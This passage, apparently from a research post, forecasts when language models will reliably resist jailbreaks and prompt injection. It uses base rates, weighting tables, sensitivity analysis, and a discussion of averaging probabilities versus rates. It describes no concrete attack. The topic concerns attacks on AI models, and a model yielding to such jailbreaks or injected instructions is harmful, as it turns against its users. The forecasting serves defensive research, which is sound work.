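| Weighted average | | | 10% | 21% |
| After doubling each rate for AI research | | | 19% | 38% |
| After a 20% never-share | | | 15% | 30% |

The weights are judgements based on the five features, and another careful person could easily choose different ones. The calculation also treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as one problem, although a model has to withstand both. This makes the result too high unless the same advance solves both. If retraining the model's weights counted as a jailbreak, a never-share of 90% would be more sensible, and the chances would fall to 2% and 4%.

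The seven traders in *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* gave an 83% chance by January 2030, compared with 8% from the same calculation. Their market deserves little weight, but giving it even a tenth of the total would raise the 8% to 16%. Carlini's survey respondents were pessimistic, and OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre doubt that a complete fix for prompt injection will ever exist. Their doubts mostly concern a stricter standard than Carlini's, so they don't contradict a 30% chance within ten years.

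### A forecast for a provable guarantee

The guarantee in question is a proof that no text in a document can make a language model act against its user's instructions. The model would have to be as useful as the best ones of 2026. Containment systems such as CaMeL don't count, because their guarantees are about the software around the model.

An 80% chance that the problem is never solved seems right for so strict a standard, especially since Pant and colleagues have already offered a proof that meeting it is impossible for models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data. Ciphers get no weight because people trust them after attacks have failed, not because anyone has proved that no attack exists. Conjectures give a rate of 1% a year, and remedies for software flaws, with one success in 96 years of waiting, give about the same, so the relative weights of these two don't affect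 the forecast.

Multiplying the rate by 10 to account for AI research gives 10% a year, or a 39% chance of an answer within five years and 63% within ten. The chance of a solution is only a fifth of that, or 8% within five years and 13% within ten. The rest is the chance that someone proves the guarantee can't exist, if such proofs are as easy to find as solutions. The forecast for whether the problem will be "resolved" by 2036 should therefore be about five times as high as the forecast for whether it will be "solved".

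### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time in the forecast for Carlini's criterion and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input (original value) | Values tried | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI research (2) | 0.5 to 10 | 4% to 51% | 9% to 70% |
| Weights (20/40/40) | All on conjectures, or all on ciphers | 6% to 20% | 13% to 37% |
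| Yearly chance of a credible defence (5%) | 2% to 15% | 11% to 26% | 22% to 42% |
| Never-share (20%) | 50% to 5% | 10% to 18% | 19% to 36% |
| Software rate (2.8%) | 1% to 5% | 12% to 20% | 23% to 37% |
| Time a model must be out (1 year) | 3 years to none | 8% to 19% | 25% to 33% |
| Conjecture rate (1%) | 0.6% to 1.4% | 15% to 16% | 29% to 31% |

The effect of AI research affects the forecast far more than any other input. This is partly because its range is so wide, but even a range of 1 to 4 would move the ten-year chance from 17% to 48%, more than any other input does. It also has the least data behind it, while the conjecture rate, which has the most, hardly matters. More work on the history of mathematics would therefore do little to improve this forecast. Measuring how long new defences last as AI attackers get stronger would help much more.

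The forecast for the guarantee depends most on the probability that it will never be achieved. Lowering that probability from 95% to 50% raises the chance of achieving the guarantee within ten years from 3% to 32%. Raising the assumed effect of AI research from 1 to 130 increases the chance only from 2% to 20%, because more research doesn't help if no proof exists.

### Averaging probabilities or rates

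The forecast for Carlini's criterion averages the probabilities from the three comparisons. Averaging the yearly rates and then calculating one probability would barely change the results with these inputs, giving 16% and 31% instead of 15% and 30%. The two methods diverge when the horizon is long and the comparisons disagree strongly, as when two equally weighted views imply half-lives of 10 and 117 years.

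| Horizon | Average of the two probabilities | Probability from the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28% | 31% |
| 100 years | 72% | 98% |

Averaging the rates assumes that the true rate lies in the middle, at 3.8% a year, and at that rate almost any problem would be solved within a century. Averaging the probabilities allows for the slow view being right, in which case the problem is more likely than not to be open after 100 years. This better represents the uncertainty of a forecaster who doesn't know which comparison applies. When several independent lines of research could each solve the problem, a forecaster should add their rates instead of averaging them.

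Averaging rates would also erase the never-share. "Never" has a rate of zero, so including it only lowers the average rate, and the chance of a solution still approaches 100% over time. If we average probabilities instead, a 20% never-share keeps that chance at or below 80% forever.

The same reasoning applies to the effect of AI research, for which the forecast used a single value of 2. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a factor of 0.5, 50% to a factor of 2 and 20% to a factor of 10 should average the three forecasts, weighted by those chances. That gives 19% within five years and 32% within ten. The five-year figure rises more because a tenfold speed-up would make an early solution much more likely, while a slowdown can lower the figure by at most the original 15 percentage points.
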